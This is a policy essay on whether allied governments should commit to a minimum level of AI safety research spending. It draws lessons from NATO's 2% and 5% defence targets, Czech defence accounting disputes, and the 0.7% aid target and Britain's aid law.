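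Inequality also weakens the comforting conclusion about the weakest effort. If only the lowest contribution counts among the three allies, the smallest stops at 1 and the others gain nothing by spending more. The group would do best if each provided about 3.3. The larger allies would therefore do better to pay part of the smallest one's bill than to criticise it, much as rich countries benefit from helping poor ones to eradicate a disease.

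Barrett is more hopeful than Hirshleifer about goods that need only one success. He is confident that a mission to stop an asteroid would be funded, because a single country would have enough at stake to pay for all of it. The two views are compatible. If one country's own benefit exceeds the full cost, it has a reason to act alone, as the United States did with polio vaccines. If the cost is higher than any one country's benefit but lower than the countries' combined benefit, they have to coordinate. Barrett's examples of this are CERN, the European particle physics laboratory founded under a 1953 treaty, and the ITER fusion reactor, which are each funded jointly by several governments.

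A reliable way to align advanced AI would be more like a vaccine than a stable climate, because once one laboratory has found and published it, a second discovery adds little. Blomquist and colleagues likewise put advances in robustness and in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a specification) in the best-effort group. If such a method cost $10 billion, that would be about 0.03% of one year's American GDP. A US government that took the risk seriously could then have reason to fund it alone. This is a fairly strong argument against the need for a joint commitment.

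However, no government can order the method as it could a rocket. Nobody knows the price, or whether any of the current approaches will work, so it is worth making several separate attempts. If three independent teams each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66%. The advantage disappears if all three try the same idea, because they will probably fail together. So if ten allies each met a minimum by funding a small copy of the same programme, they would add far less than if they pooled the money or divided up the approaches.

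Countries' contributions to testing mostly add up. One institute may be good at measuring whether a model can help with cyberattacks, while another may test it in Japanese or Korean, and together they cover more. Blomquist and colleagues say the same of jointly developing standards for assessing safety. But they put basic monitoring in the weakest-effort group, since an unsafe model from a country that does no checks can cause harm elsewhere. They also warn that developers may move to places with lighter rules. These gaps in monitoring and regulation are not mainly due to a lack of research money, so more funding for the British institute would not close them.

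National resilience is a country's ability to withstand an AI-assisted attack or accident, for example through well-protected hospitals and power grids. Each government's spending on resilience mostly protects its own people, so it has a strong incentive to pay even without a shared commitment. But for threats that cross borders, such as an engineered disease, the allies' safety depends most on the least prepared country.

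| Kind of work | How efforts mostly combine | What a separate minimum for each ally would add |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment methods | Best effort | Little, unless allies pool money or try different ideas |
| Model testing | Sum, with some weakest-effort gaps | A good deal, if institutes divide up the tests |
| National resilience | Weakest effort for threats that spread; otherwise mostly local | More protection at home, though the weakest countries may need help |

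A single budget line called "AI safety" can cover all three kinds of work. If allies agree only on an amount, they don't settle whether the money goes to the kinds where a shared commitment is useful.

### Defence and safety research compared

Governments set defence budgets in response to an enemy that voters can name, and when that enemy buys more weapons, finance ministers find it harder to refuse the generals. AI safety research has no comparable opponent. Some of the danger comes from hostile states and criminals, but some comes from accidents with systems that an ally's own companies have built. Security incidents can briefly create similar pressure to spend, as they did in Britain in October 2026, but one incident doesn't sustain that pressure for ten years as a hostile army does.

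Rivals' spending also affects defence and safety budgets differently. Chinese investment in missiles gives the allies a reason to spend more on defence, whereas Chinese investment in published safety research gives them a reason to spend less on their own, because they can use the results for free. Chinese investment in more capable AI may reduce allied safety budgets even more, because the allies may decide to spend the money on keeping up. Blomquist and colleagues describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is better off if both invest in safety but neither wants to do so while the other races ahead.

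Domestic politics favours defence as well. Aircraft orders support factories and bases support the towns around them, so members of parliament have local reasons to defend the spending. The AI Security Institute's budget pays for researchers and testing, which give fewer members a local reason to defend it. Its clearest supporters in business are technology companies, which can help it in a spending round through groups such as techUK. But the institute tests products from some of the same industry, and companies' support may weaken when it finds problems.

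Another difference is that safety research usually protects other countries only if they can read and use it, whereas an ally's war plans can protect a country that never sees them. Much AI research is published openly, and Blomquist and colleagues point out that free papers and open-source code have long been normal in the field. But some of the most important findings are exceptions. A detailed account of how a model helped testers design a weapon would also help people who want one, and developers may object to publishing tests that reveal how their systems work. Governments can share such results with a few trusted allies, but this is closer to sharing intelligence than to open science.

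Deterrence is meant to leave a rival worse off, or at least no better off, and an alliance can usually decide whom it will defend. Published safety research helps everyone, including governments that have refused to pay. Suppose a rival outside the group values the research at 2 ln G. The best total for all four countries is then 12, but three allies that count only their own benefits will choose 10. The allies can still be glad that the rival uses their work, because an AI accident in Shanghai could harm people in Seoul or San Francisco. Protecting allies is a familiar argument for defence spending, but governments may find safety research harder to justify to taxpayers because some of it makes a rival's AI more reliable.

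It sounds even less attractive when the research also makes AI more capable. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". Better tools for understanding what happens inside a model can help its developers find dangerous behaviour and build a stronger model. Making a model more reliable removes a hazard and improves the product. They think test procedures, incident reporting, access controls and shutdown mechanisms are easier to separate from progress in capabilities.

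Safer methods may also be commercially or militarily useful, which gives companies and governments a reason to fund the research rather than free ride, but also a reason to keep the results to themselves. An allied minimum could therefore increase spending on dual-purpose work without increasing the amount of research that other countries can use. Some defence spending is also dual-purpose, such as spending on engines that are later used in airliners, but NATO can protect its members without publishing the engine designs.

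### Is safety research really a public good?

The claim that AI safety is a global public good became prominent after the Venice meeting of 2024. FAR.AI, a research organisation that hosted the event through its Safe AI Forum, reports in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that former heads of state joined the scientists for the later part of the programme. In the resulting statement, IDAIS argued that losing control of advanced AI, or its malicious use, could be catastrophic for all of humanity, so states should treat safety as a global public good and govern it together.

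The scientists asked states to make safety research an area of cooperation, "distinct from broader geostrategic competition" over AI capabilities. They wanted joint funding for verification research mainly because states will not trust a method for checking AI systems if a rival paid for it and designed it alone, and less because the cost is too high for one country. This argument is a good one, and it has no close equivalent in Olson and Zeckhauser's model, where a unit of defence is worth the same whoever pays for it.

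Still, Blomquist and colleagues conclude that avoiding a global danger can be a public good even where some of the tools for doing so are not. Everyone would benefit from a world without AI catastrophes, and nobody can easily be kept out of it. But they note that researchers, computing power and funding are all limited, and that people can withhold them. A chip that runs a safety experiment in London cannot run another one in Tokyo at the same time. Patents, trade secrets and security classification can also keep a useful tool in a few hands, and a state may want this to preserve a technological lead.

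Published safety research also makes AI systems safer only if developers use it. If researchers publish a technique that makes models more honest but slower, companies may decide not to use it, and the research then protects almost no one even though it is available to everyone. Defence has less of this problem because the government that pays for an army also commands it. IDAIS proposed that states could make access to their markets conditional on meeting global safety standards, which would give developers a reason to use safety methods. Countries cannot easily exclude anyone from the benefits of a pure public good, but they could exclude developers that refused to meet the standards from their markets.

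A more political objection is that calling safety a common responsibility can place too little of it on the few companies and states that build the most advanced systems and have the most power to make them safe. Blomquist and colleagues warn that describing safety as a global public good may blur their accountability. It may also discourage companies from paying for research whose results they would have to share. In defence, taxpayers pay because a foreign state creates the threat. If a domestic company creates the risk and profits from it, many people would reasonably ask why taxpayers in ten countries should pay to reduce it.

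Despite this objection, there is still a case for public money, because companies have weak incentives to fund work that helps their competitors as much as themselves, and outsiders need researchers who do not depend on the developers. The objection does show that who benefits and who pays are separate questions. A government could charge AI developers for testing their models, count that money separately from its own contribution, and spend public funds on open research that no company would finance. The allies would then have a smaller bill, but they would still have to agree on how to divide it.

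## Did NATO's spending target raise defence spending?

In 2014, when NATO's leaders promised to aim for defence budgets of 2% of GDP, the alliance's European members and Canada together spent 1.40%. By 2025 they spent about 2.3%. Three quarters of that increase came after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so the target can explain only part of it. The target probably helped stop budgets from shrinking before the invasion, and later the United States could hold the slowest allies to a number they had already accepted.

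### From 2% to 5%

According to NATO, defence ministers agreed on the 2% guideline in 2006. In 2014 only the United States, Britain and Greece met it, and spending by the European members and Canada was still falling. After Russia annexed Crimea, the heads of government adopted the guideline themselves at a summit in Wales in September 2014.

In the Wales declaration, allies promised less than people tend to remember. Those below 2% would halt any decline in spending, aim to raise it in real terms as their economies grew, and "aim to move towards the 2% guideline within a decade". An ally that went from 1.0% to 1.2% by 2024 would have met the wording of that last promise. The leaders also set a goal of spending 20% of defence budgets on major equipment, including related research and development.

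This was a spending target, and a soft one. At Vilnius in 2023 the leaders turned it into a minimum, with an "enduring commitment" to at least 2% every year. In 2024, the first full year after that promise, 13 of the 31 allies with armed forces were below it. (Iceland, the thirty-second member, has none.)

At The Hague in June 2025, the allies raised their spending target to 5% of GDP by 2035. At least 3.5% is for core defence, meaning the forces and weapons that NATO has long counted as defence spending. Up to 1.5% can be related investment, such as protecting infrastructure and computer networks, preparing civilians for emergencies, and supporting innovation and the arms industry. Each government must submit annual plans that show a "credible, incremental path" to the 3.5%, and the allies will review the pace and balance of spending in 2029.

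CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), a briefing from a Washington research centre, describes the annual plans as a departure from the Wales terms. The plans matter because governments that delay have to raise spending faster later. A government that spends 2.0% of GDP on defence in 2026 and wants to reach 3.5% in 2035 has to raise its defence budget 6.4% a year faster than its economy grows. If it waits until 2031 to start, it has to raise the budget 15% a year faster than its economy grows.

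All of these promises rest on peer pressure. Tomáš Kučera, an academic at Charles University in Prague, told iDNES.cz (*Neplnění závazků vůči NATO může oslabit důvěryhodnost země, shodují se experti*, 2026) that an ally faces no legal penalty for missing the target but may lose influence. His colleague Tomáš Weiss added that NATO cannot expel a member, but other members may think differently about helping a state that keeps breaking its word.

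### How many allies reached 2%

All the counts below except those in the last row come from the spending table in NATO's *The Secretary General's Annual Report 2025* (March 2026). They leave out Iceland and treat a rounded 2.00% as reaching the target.

| Year | Allies at 2% or more | Allies with armed forces | Share of GDP, European members and Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 | 27 | 1.40% |
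| 2015 | 4 | 27 | 1.40% |
| 2016 | 4 | 27 | 1.41% |
| 2017 | 3 | 28 | 1.45% |
| 2018 | 5 | 28 | 1.48% |
| 2019 | 6 | 28 | 1.51% |
| 2020 | 8 | 29 | 1.69% |
| 2021 | 6 | 29 | 1.62% |
| 2022 | 7 | 29 | 1.62% |
| 2023 | 10 | 30 | 1.71% |
| 2024 | 18 | 31 | 1.97% |
| 2025, March estimate | 31 | 31 | 2.33% |
| 2025, July revision | 28 | 31 | About 2.3% |

Almost all allies kept the easiest of their Wales promises. By 2019 every ally except Belgium was spending more in real terms than in 2014, and Belgium was spending 0.2% less. Progress towards the 2% target was much slower. Seven years into the ten-year period, six of 29 allies had reached it.

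The number of allies that met the 2% guideline in 2024, the last year of the Wales decade, depends on when the count was made. Fox Business' *How much are NATO member countries spending on defense?* (2025) gives 23, using NATO's figures from that summer. By the following March the number was 18. Albania, Bulgaria, Montenegro and North Macedonia had all fallen below the guideline, with Albania at 1.35%. Revisions to GDP partly explain such changes. NATO notes that an ally may have met the guideline on the GDP estimate available when it set its budget, then missed it once statisticians revised the estimate upwards.

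The same thing happened to the 2025 figures. In March, NATO reported that every ally had met 2%. In June its secretary general, Mark Rutte, confirmed that Czechia, Slovenia and Albania had fallen short, according to Radio Prague International's *NATO chief* (2026). New figures released on 7 July put Albania at 1.48%, Slovenia at 1.57% and Czechia at 1.86%, according to Reuters' *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP* (2026). *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, says the March figures were estimates that relied on the allies' spending plans, whereas the July figures use what they spent.

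Slovenia had planned to raise its spending by about half in a single year but managed a much smaller increase. Even so, all three revisions were large compared with the margins by which these countries had claimed to meet the target, and they came a little over three months after full compliance was reported.

### What counts, and who checks

NATO has used a common definition of defence spending since 1963. It covers what a national government pays for its own armed forces, for those of other allies, or for the alliance as a whole. That includes the pensions of retired soldiers, and research and development even when the project never produces a weapon. Military aid to another ally counts as spending by the donor, not the recipient. Spending on police and coast guards counts only in proportion to the units that have military training and equipment, can serve under military command and could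 realistically deploy abroad. Civil defence does not count. An ally may include the military part of a project that also serves civilians if it can identify or estimate the cost of that part.

Each ally's defence ministry applies these rules to its own budget and reports the result. NATO staff review the reports and combine them with GDP data from the OECD, the European Commission and the International Monetary Fund.

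The review lowered Czechia's reported defence spending. In August 2025 NATO's tables showed infrastructure as 14.07% of Czech defence spending that year, or 23.6 billion koruna, twice the sum for 2024. Much of it was for roads and railways. Centrum.cz's *Česko vykázalo v obraně rekordní sumu na infrastrukturu. NATO většinu neuznalo* (2026) puts the share after the review at 5.74%. This implies that the review excluded about 14 billion koruna, or about 0.17% of Czech GDP. That is enough on its own to explain the fall in reported defence spending from 2.01% to 1.86% of GDP.

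Jan Pavel, a former member of the Czech budget watchdog, used the example of a bridge to explain the rule to the same outlet. If civilian traffic needs a bridge that can bear 40 tonnes and the army's tanks need 60, only the extra cost of the stronger bridge is defence spending. The Czech government had in effect counted the full cost of such bridges. According to e15's *Bude NATO jezdit vlakem na Karlštejn?*, Martin Kupka, then the transport minister, said openly that counting transport projects as defence would not affect the budget balance because it was really a repainting of the spending. Supporters of a spending minimum for AI safety research would call this the opposite of additional spending.

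The practice continued after a change of government. The parties of the next prime minister, Andrej Babiš, had mocked such accounting in opposition, but in office they counted 19.6 billion koruna of transport projects as defence for 2026, including a road junction near Brno and work on the railway to Karlštejn. The budget watchdog doubted that NATO would accept these projects. Excluding them, e15 put actual defence spending at 1.73% of GDP, below the 2% that Czech law requires.

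Babiš then publicised NATO's objections, saying that Czechia had reported 2.06% for 2026 but NATO had calculated 1.78%, according to Radio Prague International's *Czechia set to miss NATO’s 2% defense spending target* (2026). His predecessors insisted that they had met the target in 2025 and accused him of lying. NATO's July tables nevertheless projected that Czechia would pass 2% in 2026. The next day, Radio Prague International's *Czechia will miss NATO's 2% defence spending target this year, Babiš says* (2026) reported Babiš's forecast that it would not. NATO should publish the final figure in mid-2027.

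NATO's checking works, but it is slow and its results are mostly not made public. When Czech journalists asked which projects NATO had rejected, its spokesperson referred them to the Czech government. An ally that wanted to criticise the Czech government could cite the final percentage but not the list of railways behind it, and other governments could not easily use the list to learn what to avoid.

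### The looser 1.5%

Five allies were on course to reach the 3.5% target for core defence in 2026, and 17 were on course to reach the 1.5% target for related investment, according to NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026). The deadline for both targets is 2035. By comparison, the number of allies at 2% rose only from three to six in the first five years after the Wales summit.

The contrast does not establish that 12 governments relabelled existing spending on roads, because the two parts of the target had different starting points. Before 2025 nobody added up what allies spent on ports, power grids, cyber defence and emergency planning, and some allies may well have been spending 1.5% of GDP on such things for years. NATO had always measured core defence spending, which stood at about 2.3% of GDP and had to rise to 3.5%.

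The contrast does show that a government can meet a target for a broad new spending category while doing little new. For a country with a GDP of $2 trillion, 1.5% is $30 billion a year. Very few governments could have planned and started that much extra investment in the year after the Hague summit. NATO also leaves this category out of the official spending tables, as ICDS notes, so the allies cannot compare each other's figures. When Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, said in Ankara that his country already invested 1.5% of GDP in defence-related projects, other governments had no published series to check his claim against.

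The looser 1.5% category may still be useful, because governments can count doubtful items there instead of in the core 3.5%. Czech governments had long counted money for the national security office, the cyber security agency and state reserves of food and fuel as defence. *Se švindlováním výdajů na obranu je konec* (e15, 2026) cites a source at NATO headquarters who said that under the Hague rules these items count only towards the 1.5%. This lowers Czech core spending by 10 to 20 billion koruna and makes the 3.5% a stricter test. But it works only because the core part has its own minimum. If the allies had promised a single 5% for everything, a government could have met most of it by spending on roads and power lines. Similarly, if allies adopted one figure for everything to do with AI security, as broad as the British package of October 2026, several might already meet it when they signed.

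### The pledge, Russia or Washington?

NATO members' pledge at the 2014 Wales summit, Russia's two attacks on Ukraine and American presidents' complaints about allied budgets may all have raised defence spending. Russia annexed Crimea only six months before the summit, so timing alone cannot separate the effects of the annexation and the pledge. The period before 2014 is more informative. The same 2% guideline had been in force for eight years without a new Russian threat or a promise by heads of government, and only three allies met it.

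Finland and Sweden offer a rough comparison group for the following years. They faced the same threat from Russia as NATO's European members, but Finland did not join NATO until 2023 and Sweden until 2024, so they had not signed the Wales pledge and were not subject to American complaints about members. Between 2014 and 2019 their combined defence spending rose by 10% in real terms, according to NATO's figures, while that of the European members and Canada rose by 20%. On that evidence, the pledge and American pressure together added a little under two percentage points a year to the growth of members' spending.

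Two countries are a very small group, though, and the result depends on the dates chosen. Sweden's reported spending jumped by 37% in 2021. If the comparison runs to that year, the two non-members increased their budgets by 36% and the members by 29%. This supports at most a modest effect before 2022, which fits the near-universal halt in cuts. Britain's record also suggests a modest effect. It spent between 2.02% and 2.08% of GDP every year from 2015 to 2019, apparently because the government treated 2% as a floor and did not want to go far above it.

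Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had a much larger effect. CSIS calculates that real spending by the European members and Canada grew by 33% between 2014 and 2022 and by 54% between 2022 and 2025. Without Finland and Sweden, which were added to the total when they joined, the second increase is about 48%, or 14% a year, compared with less than 4% a year before 2022. The target was the same 2% for most of this period, so it cannot explain the acceleration.

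The countries nearest Russia raised their spending most, even though all the members had signed the same text, as we would expect if fear of Russia drives spending. The table gives simple averages of countries' defence spending as a share of GDP, using NATO's March estimates for 2025.

| Countries | 2014 | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland | 1.4% | 2.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% |
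| Finland, Sweden (joined 2023 and 2024) | 1.3% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| Belgium, Italy, Portugal, Spain | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 2.0% |

The four eastern allies' average defence spending passed 2% of GDP by 2021 and then rose well above what NATO was asking for at the time. These four and Greece are the only allies that expect to exceed 3.5% in 2026. Greece has long armed itself mainly against Turkey, another NATO member.

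The increase in the last row is harder to attribute to Russia. Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain raised their average defence spending by about a third of a percentage point of GDP in the ten years after the Wales summit, which included both Russian attacks, and then by more than half a point in 2025 alone. Belgium's real spending rose by 58% that year and Spain's by 45%. Canada, which is also far from the fighting in Ukraine, increased its budget by 41%.

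Donald Trump returned to the White House in 2025. McNeil (2025), in *All NATO members projected to hit old spending target*, attributes the rise in European budgets both to the war in Ukraine and to Trump, who had warned that Washington might not defend allies that failed to meet their commitments. During his first term, when there was no major war in Europe, real spending by the European members and Canada grew by an average of 4.6% a year from 2017 to 2020, compared with 2.4% in the two years before. These figures slightly overstate the effect of American pressure, because Canada alone supplied a third of the increase in 2017 and then cut its spending by 7% in 2018. Pressure without a major war therefore seems to have had a modest effect. The distant allies raised spending quickly only when the war and the pressure coincided.

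The 2% figure itself also had an effect. For 2025, ten allies reported spending between 2.00% and 2.05%, according to the German broadcaster DW. Countries as different as Canada, Albania and France would hardly have arrived at almost the same share if each had simply bought the forces it thought it needed. They were aiming at 2%, whether because they had promised it or because the United States was watching, and they stopped once they reached it. This clustering is good evidence that a target changes what governments report, but weaker evidence about what they spend, since three of the ten turned out to be below 2%.

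These comparisons suggest that Russia accounts for most of the increase near its borders and that American pressure mattered more in countries further west, where the target determined how far governments raised spending. They cannot show precisely how much each cause contributed, because there are only about 30 countries and the main events affected nearly all of them.

This evidence fits Olson and Zeckhauser's view that moral pressure on small allies is useless fairly well. From 2014 to 2021 the distant allies faced published figures, annual summits and plenty of criticism, but their spending barely changed. It rose in 2025 in response to something closer to a threat. According to CSIS, Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, kept up this pressure in June 2026 by announcing a six-month review of US forces in Europe and saying that America's "annual NATO dues" would depend on whether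 other countries met their targets. If he meant the common funds, the money at stake is small, since the United States pays 14.9% of about €4.6 billion, or some €685 million a year. The troops are a stronger form of leverage, and no government has shown that it has comparable leverage over its allies in AI safety.

### Money or capability?

Critics of the 2% target object that it measures spending rather than military capability. Raising military pensions by €1 billion counts as much towards the target as spending €1 billion on air defence. A large purchase can also lift a country above 2% for a year. Bulgaria reached 3.15% in 2019, when it paid in advance for American fighter jets, and fell back to 1.59% in 2020.

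Changes in GDP also affect the share of GDP that a country spends on defence. In 2020 the share for the European members and Canada rose from 1.51% to 1.69%, the biggest annual increase until 2024. Real spending grew by less than 5%, which would have raised the share to only about 1.58% if their economies had stayed the same size. The rest of the rise came from the pandemic, which shrank their economies. In 2022 Norway increased its defence budget by 15% in kroner, but high gas prices raised its GDP so much that its share fell from 1.68% to 1.46%.

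The goal of spending 20% of defence budgets on equipment was meant to address part of this criticism, and allies have largely met it. CSIS finds that the average share spent on equipment rose from 13% in 2014 to nearly 32% in 2025, while the share for personnel fell from almost 60% to 35%. Only Belgium, Albania and Estonia missed the equipment goal in 2025, according to DW. Estonia missed it despite spending 3.42% of GDP on defence, far more than Spain, which met it. The two measures give quite different impressions of which allies are doing well, and neither measures an army's ability to fight.

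Defenders of the target can fairly reply that NATO does not rely on it alone. Under a separate four-year planning process, the allies agree on what kinds of operation they should be able to carry out, NATO's military commanders work out the minimum forces required, and each ally takes on a share of them. NATO then assesses whether governments are supplying the forces asked of them. The targets agreed through this process in June 2025 call for five times as much air and missile defence and thousands more armoured vehicles. A percentage of GDP is still useful because much of the detailed planning is secret, while voters and finance ministers can follow a single public number from year to year. NATO describes the 2% as an indicator of political resolve, which is a more modest claim than saying it measures military strength.

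No body works out which AI safety tests and methods a group of countries needs and then assigns them to individual governments, as NATO's planning process does for military capabilities. A spending minimum for AI safety would therefore have to work without such a process, and the criticism that it measures only money would apply more strongly than it does to NATO's target.

Before the Hague summit, Spain's government used the argument about capability to win an exemption from NATO's new target, saying it could supply everything the alliance asked of it for 2.1% of GDP. This position is reasonable in principle, because the alliance loses nothing if Spain can provide the forces it owes for less. But Spain made the estimate itself and benefits from a low one, and outsiders cannot check it because they are not allowed to see the targets it is based on. Spain also spent less than 2% of GDP on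 defence every year from the Wales summit through 2024.

Spain's exemption did not break up the agreement, and Spain repeated its objection to the 5% target in Ankara a year later. The exemption's effect on other allies may take longer to appear. Janes' *Ankara summit underscores NATO unity as defence spending risks persist* (2026), from a defence intelligence company, treats whether the allies can sustain the necessary increases until 2035 as an open question. The annual plans should show early which governments intend to try. Czechia has no exemption, but its government intends to keep defence spending at no more than 2.1% of GDP after 2027, the same share that Spain had to negotiate for.

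## Have governments kept their promise to spend 0.7% of national income on aid?

Most governments have not kept this promise. In 2025, only four of the 34 donors in the OECD's Development Assistance Committee gave more than 0.7% of their gross national income in aid, and together the 34 gave 0.26%. Many of the others did not strictly break a promise, because the UN resolution that set the figure asked only for their best efforts. Britain went further than almost any other donor by making 0.7% a legal duty in 2015, but it stopped meeting that duty in 2021 without repealing the law.

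### Where the figure came from

In 1958 the World Council of Churches called on rich countries to spend at least 1% of national income on helping poor ones. Clemens and Moss (2005), in *Ghost of 0.7%*, think the council probably chose 1% because it was a round number and about twice the public and private money then reaching poor countries.

Economists reached a similar figure by estimating how much a poor country had to invest to grow at a chosen rate and subtracting what it saved. Suppose each extra dollar of yearly output requires $4 of capital. A country with a yearly output of $100 million must invest $20 million to grow by 5%. If it saves $15 million, it needs the other $5 million from abroad. Developing countries as a whole were estimated to need around $10 billion a year from abroad, or 1% of rich countries' income in 1961.

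OECD's *The 0.7% ODA/GNI target* points out that a goal for all money flows was flawed because governments can't control private investment. In 1969 the Pearson Commission, which the World Bank's president had helped to create, therefore proposed a goal for official aid alone. At the time, official money made up between two thirds and three quarters of the total. A former staff member told Clemens and Moss that the commission's staff had debated 0.70% and 0.75%, and had chosen 0.70% as "simple, attainable and adequate".

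The commission wanted every donor to reach 0.7% by 1980. The UN's member states agreed to something weaker in October 1970. The General Assembly's *International Development Strategy for the Second United Nations Development Decade* (1970) said that each rich country "will exert its best efforts" to reach 0.7% by the middle of the decade, but did not define best efforts. Later UN declarations were no firmer, and Clemens and Moss found that no government had promised at the UN to reach 0.7% before 2005. People have often remembered the resolution as stronger than it was. British officials wrote in the Department for International Development's *International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* (2015) that it had "committed" rich countries to providing the money.

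Clemens and Moss also repeated the original calculation with data for 2003. Poor countries were saving more by then, rich countries were much richer, and private investment had overtaken aid. The same method gave an aid target of 0.01% of rich countries' income for the poorest countries, and a negative target for developing countries as a whole. Clemens and Moss use these figures to show that the conditions behind the 0.7% target no longer held, not to recommend new targets.

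### Who has reached 0.7%

Donors together gave 0.54% of their national income in 1961, nine years before the resolution that set the 0.7% target. They gave 0.34% in 2024, according to DevelopmentAid's *International aid fell sharply in 2025, says OECD* (2026), and 0.26% in 2025. Aid in 2025 totalled $174.3 billion, according to OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). It would have been about $470 billion if every donor had given 0.7%.

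Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Luxembourg and the Netherlands had all passed 0.7% by 2005. That year Britain, France, Finland, Ireland, Belgium and Spain promised to reach it by 2015. Britain did so in 2013 and stayed there for eight years. It was only the sixth country to reach the target regularly, according to *Management of the official development assistance spending target*, a 2025 note from the Independent Commission for Aid Impact, which scrutinises British aid. None of the other five countries that made the promise in 2005 has reached it regularly. Germany has reached 0.7% in some years, but only because it spent heavily on refugees inside Germany.

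Britain and the Netherlands used to meet the 0.7% target but no longer do. The four countries above it in 2025 were Norway (1.03%), Luxembourg (0.99%), Sweden (0.85%) and Denmark (0.72%).

Total aid fell by 23.1% in real terms that year, the largest annual fall on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9%, which accounted for three quarters of the total drop. Germany cut by 17.4%, France by 10.9%, Britain by 10.8% and Japan by 5.6%. Excluding the United States, aid fell by between 8% and 9%. The OECD expects a further drop of 5.8% in 2026.

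The United States has never accepted the target, so its aid cut did not break a promise to reach 0.7%. Clemens and Moss quote Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, on the Nixon administration's "aversion to targetry", and say that no administration up to 2005 had changed that position. If US national income is taken as roughly $30 trillion, US aid in 2025 was about 0.1% of GNI, and the other donors together gave about 0.4% of theirs. The other donors were still far below 0.7%, so the US refusal to accept the target explains only part of the failure to meet it.

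### What the British law required

The UK Parliament's *International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Act 2015* requires the responsible minister to ensure that aid reaches 0.7% of gross national income in 2015 and every later year. A minister who misses the target must explain why in a statement to Parliament and describe any steps to meet it the following year. The explanation can refer to the economy, to taxes, public spending and borrowing, or to events abroad.

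Under Section 3, this statement is the "only means of securing accountability", and missing the target does not make anything the government does unlawful. The courts therefore cannot enforce the commitment, even though it is binding.

British aid was 0.7% of GNI in each of the Act's first six years. Officials aimed to hit the target to two decimal places, which left a margin of about £100 million either way. The aid ministry had to adjust its own spending at the end of each year to make up for other departments' errors. It often did this by bringing a payment to an international body forward into that year or delaying it until the next.

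This precision meant that the government treated 0.7% as a maximum as well as a minimum, which ICAI says no other donor did. When the pandemic shrank the economy in 2020, the ministry cut about £2.5 billion of aid during the year because forecasts of national income were low. The forecasts proved too pessimistic, and it ended up spending £1.43 billion less than originally planned. Aid was still 0.7% of GNI, so the government met its target despite the cuts.

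The Act itself probably did not keep spending up in those years. Britain had reached 0.7% two years before Parliament passed it, and all three main parties had promised both the money and the law in their 2010 manifestos. Other countries' records also suggest that a law matters less than the politics behind it. Belgium, the only other donor with 0.7% in law, has never met the target, while Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Luxembourg have met it without one.

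The Act probably made the first cut more awkward, because without a legal duty the government might well have faced no vote on it. When ministers announced the cut in November 2020, they said they would look at changing the law. They later dropped that plan, but the Speaker of the House of Commons pressed them to let MPs decide, and they won the vote in July 2021 by only 333 to 298.

### Why the law did not stop the cuts

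The government first presented the reduction to 0.5% in 2021 as a temporary response to the pandemic. It promised to return to 0.7% once official forecasts showed that it was no longer borrowing for day-to-day spending and that underlying debt was falling, both on a "sustainable" basis. HM Treasury (2021) argued that the Act allowed the reduction, because it lists fiscal circumstances among the possible reasons for missing the target.

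Lawyers disagreed about whether ministers could plan to miss the target. Lord Garnier, a former solicitor general, wrote that the government had to aim for 0.7% until Parliament changed the law and "cannot deliberately aim off or fire blanks". The International Planned Parenthood Federation, a charity that had lost its funding, asked the High Court for a judicial review, arguing in part that the government had unlawfully disregarded the target. The court refused permission because it thought ministers had acted within the Act.

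A select committee had warned MPs about this weakness in 2010, when it examined a nearly identical draft and concluded that the list of acceptable reasons would give governments "an easy excuse". Fox (2025), in *Breaching the 0.7% international aid target*, reports that nobody mentioned this advice in the Commons debates on the 2015 Act, and that MPs in committee dealt with the two clauses on accountability in five minutes. Fox, who directs the Hansard Society, a research body that studies Parliament, argues that because all the parties supported the target, few MPs asked what would happen if a later government did not.

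In February 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced that aid would fall to 0.3% by 2027 to pay for higher defence spending. The Treasury estimated that, compared with keeping aid at 0.5%, this would save £6.5 billion, the same amount as the planned increase in the defence budget. NATO allies were pressing Britain to spend more on defence, and no outside pressure to maintain aid was as strong.

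The development minister called 0.3% the "new normal". The ONE Campaign, an anti-poverty group, threatened to sue, arguing that an indefinite change of priorities was not an emergency. In July 2025 ministers made the statement that the Act requires for 2024, again relying on its passage about departures from the target, according to the UK Parliament's *0.7 per cent of GNI on ODA target 2024* (2025).

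Britain spent £13.0 billion on aid in 2025, or 0.43% of gross national income, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO). Reaching 0.7% would have cost about £8 billion more. That year the FCDO stopped adjusting its spending at the end of the year to reach a set share. It now has a fixed cash budget, which makes planning easier but means it doesn't automatically spend more when other departments spend less. Bond, a network of British aid organisations, says in *How UK ODA cuts were effectively more than doubled* (2026) that this change deepened the 2025 cut to at least £1.2 billion.

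### Refugee costs at home

Since 1988 the DAC has let donors count as aid some of the cost of supporting refugees and asylum seekers during their first year in the donor country, including housing, food, health care and schooling. Suppose a government gives £8 billion in aid abroad and spends £2 billion on housing refugees at home, which it would have had to do anyway. If it counts the housing, it reports £10 billion in aid, although nobody abroad has received anything extra. If its aid budget is fixed at £10 billion, counting the housing means cutting £2 billion from its work abroad.

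In 2025 donors counted $23.0 billion of these costs as aid, 13.2% of the total. Without them, aid would have been about 0.23% of GNI instead of 0.26%.

The effect was much larger in Britain. The table's figures for the years up to 2024 come from ICAI, and the refugee share for 2025 comes from Charity Times' *UK aid spend falls by over £1 billion in 2025*.

| Year | Reported British aid, share of GNI | Refugee costs at home, share of aid | Other aid, share of GNI |
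|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.70% | 4.3% | 0.67% |
| 2022 | 0.51% | 28.9% | 0.36% |
| 2023 | 0.58% | 27.9% | 0.42% |
| 2024 | 0.50% | 20.1% | 0.40% |
| 2025 | 0.43% | 18.3% | 0.35% |

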